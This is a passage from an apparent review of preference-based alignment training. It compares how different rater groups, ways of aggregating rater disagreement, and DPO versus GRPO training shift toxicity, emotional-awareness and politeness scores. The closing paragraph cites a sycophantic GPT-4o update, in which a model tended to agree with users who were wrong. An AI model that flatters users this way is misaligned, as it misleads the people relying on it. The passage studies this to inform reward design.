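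Changing the raters can therefore have the same effect as changing the weights. On the sleeping-tablet question, response A won when helpfulness had more than 55% of the weight. If a second group of raters gave A 0.5 for safety instead of 0.3, A would win when helpfulness had more than 44%. At equal weights, B wins with the first group's scores and A wins with the second group's.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on ratings from different groups. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by a further 3.5 percentage points. Ratings from liberals led to emotional-awareness scores 4.9 points higher than ratings from conservatives did. How the researchers handled disagreement made a larger difference:

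| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The last method discards most of the data, which may explain its weak result. But averaging, which also leaves one label per response, did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the number of labels is probably not the whole explanation. A majority vote discards strong minority ratings, and those ratings may help the model recognise borderline toxicity. GPT-4o-mini judged the outputs and agreed with human experts in 85% of cases. The results might differ for other subjects, such as medical safety.

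### Style and tone

Of the reinforcement-learning experiments above, only the one by Li and colleagues rewarded a quality close to style, namely politeness. Politeness scores rose by 0.08 to 0.11, but the rise may not reflect style alone, because a courteous refusal can score higher than a harmful answer on both politeness and safety. A better test would compare responses that both refuse or both comply. For example, when asked for a bomb recipe, the original and trained models both refused, but only the trained one offered other help.

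The rater study tested a category related to tone. Ali and colleagues trained models with DPO on toxicity ratings, emotional-awareness ratings, or both, and with GRPO on both:

| Training | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, toxicity only | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| DPO, both | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| GRPO, both | −0.020 | +0.029 |

Adding emotional awareness made the reduction in toxicity about a third smaller, and the small gain in emotional awareness was not statistically significant. GRPO did much worse than DPO with the same amount of data, but the comparison used only one setup of each. The combined runs used only one mix of the two kinds of ratings, so they don't show whether a smaller share of emotional awareness ratings would have preserved more of the reduction in toxicity.

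Tone can also matter for safety, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update showed. A developer who rewards warmth or politeness should check whether the model has become more likely to agree with users who are wrong, because a politeness score would not measure this.
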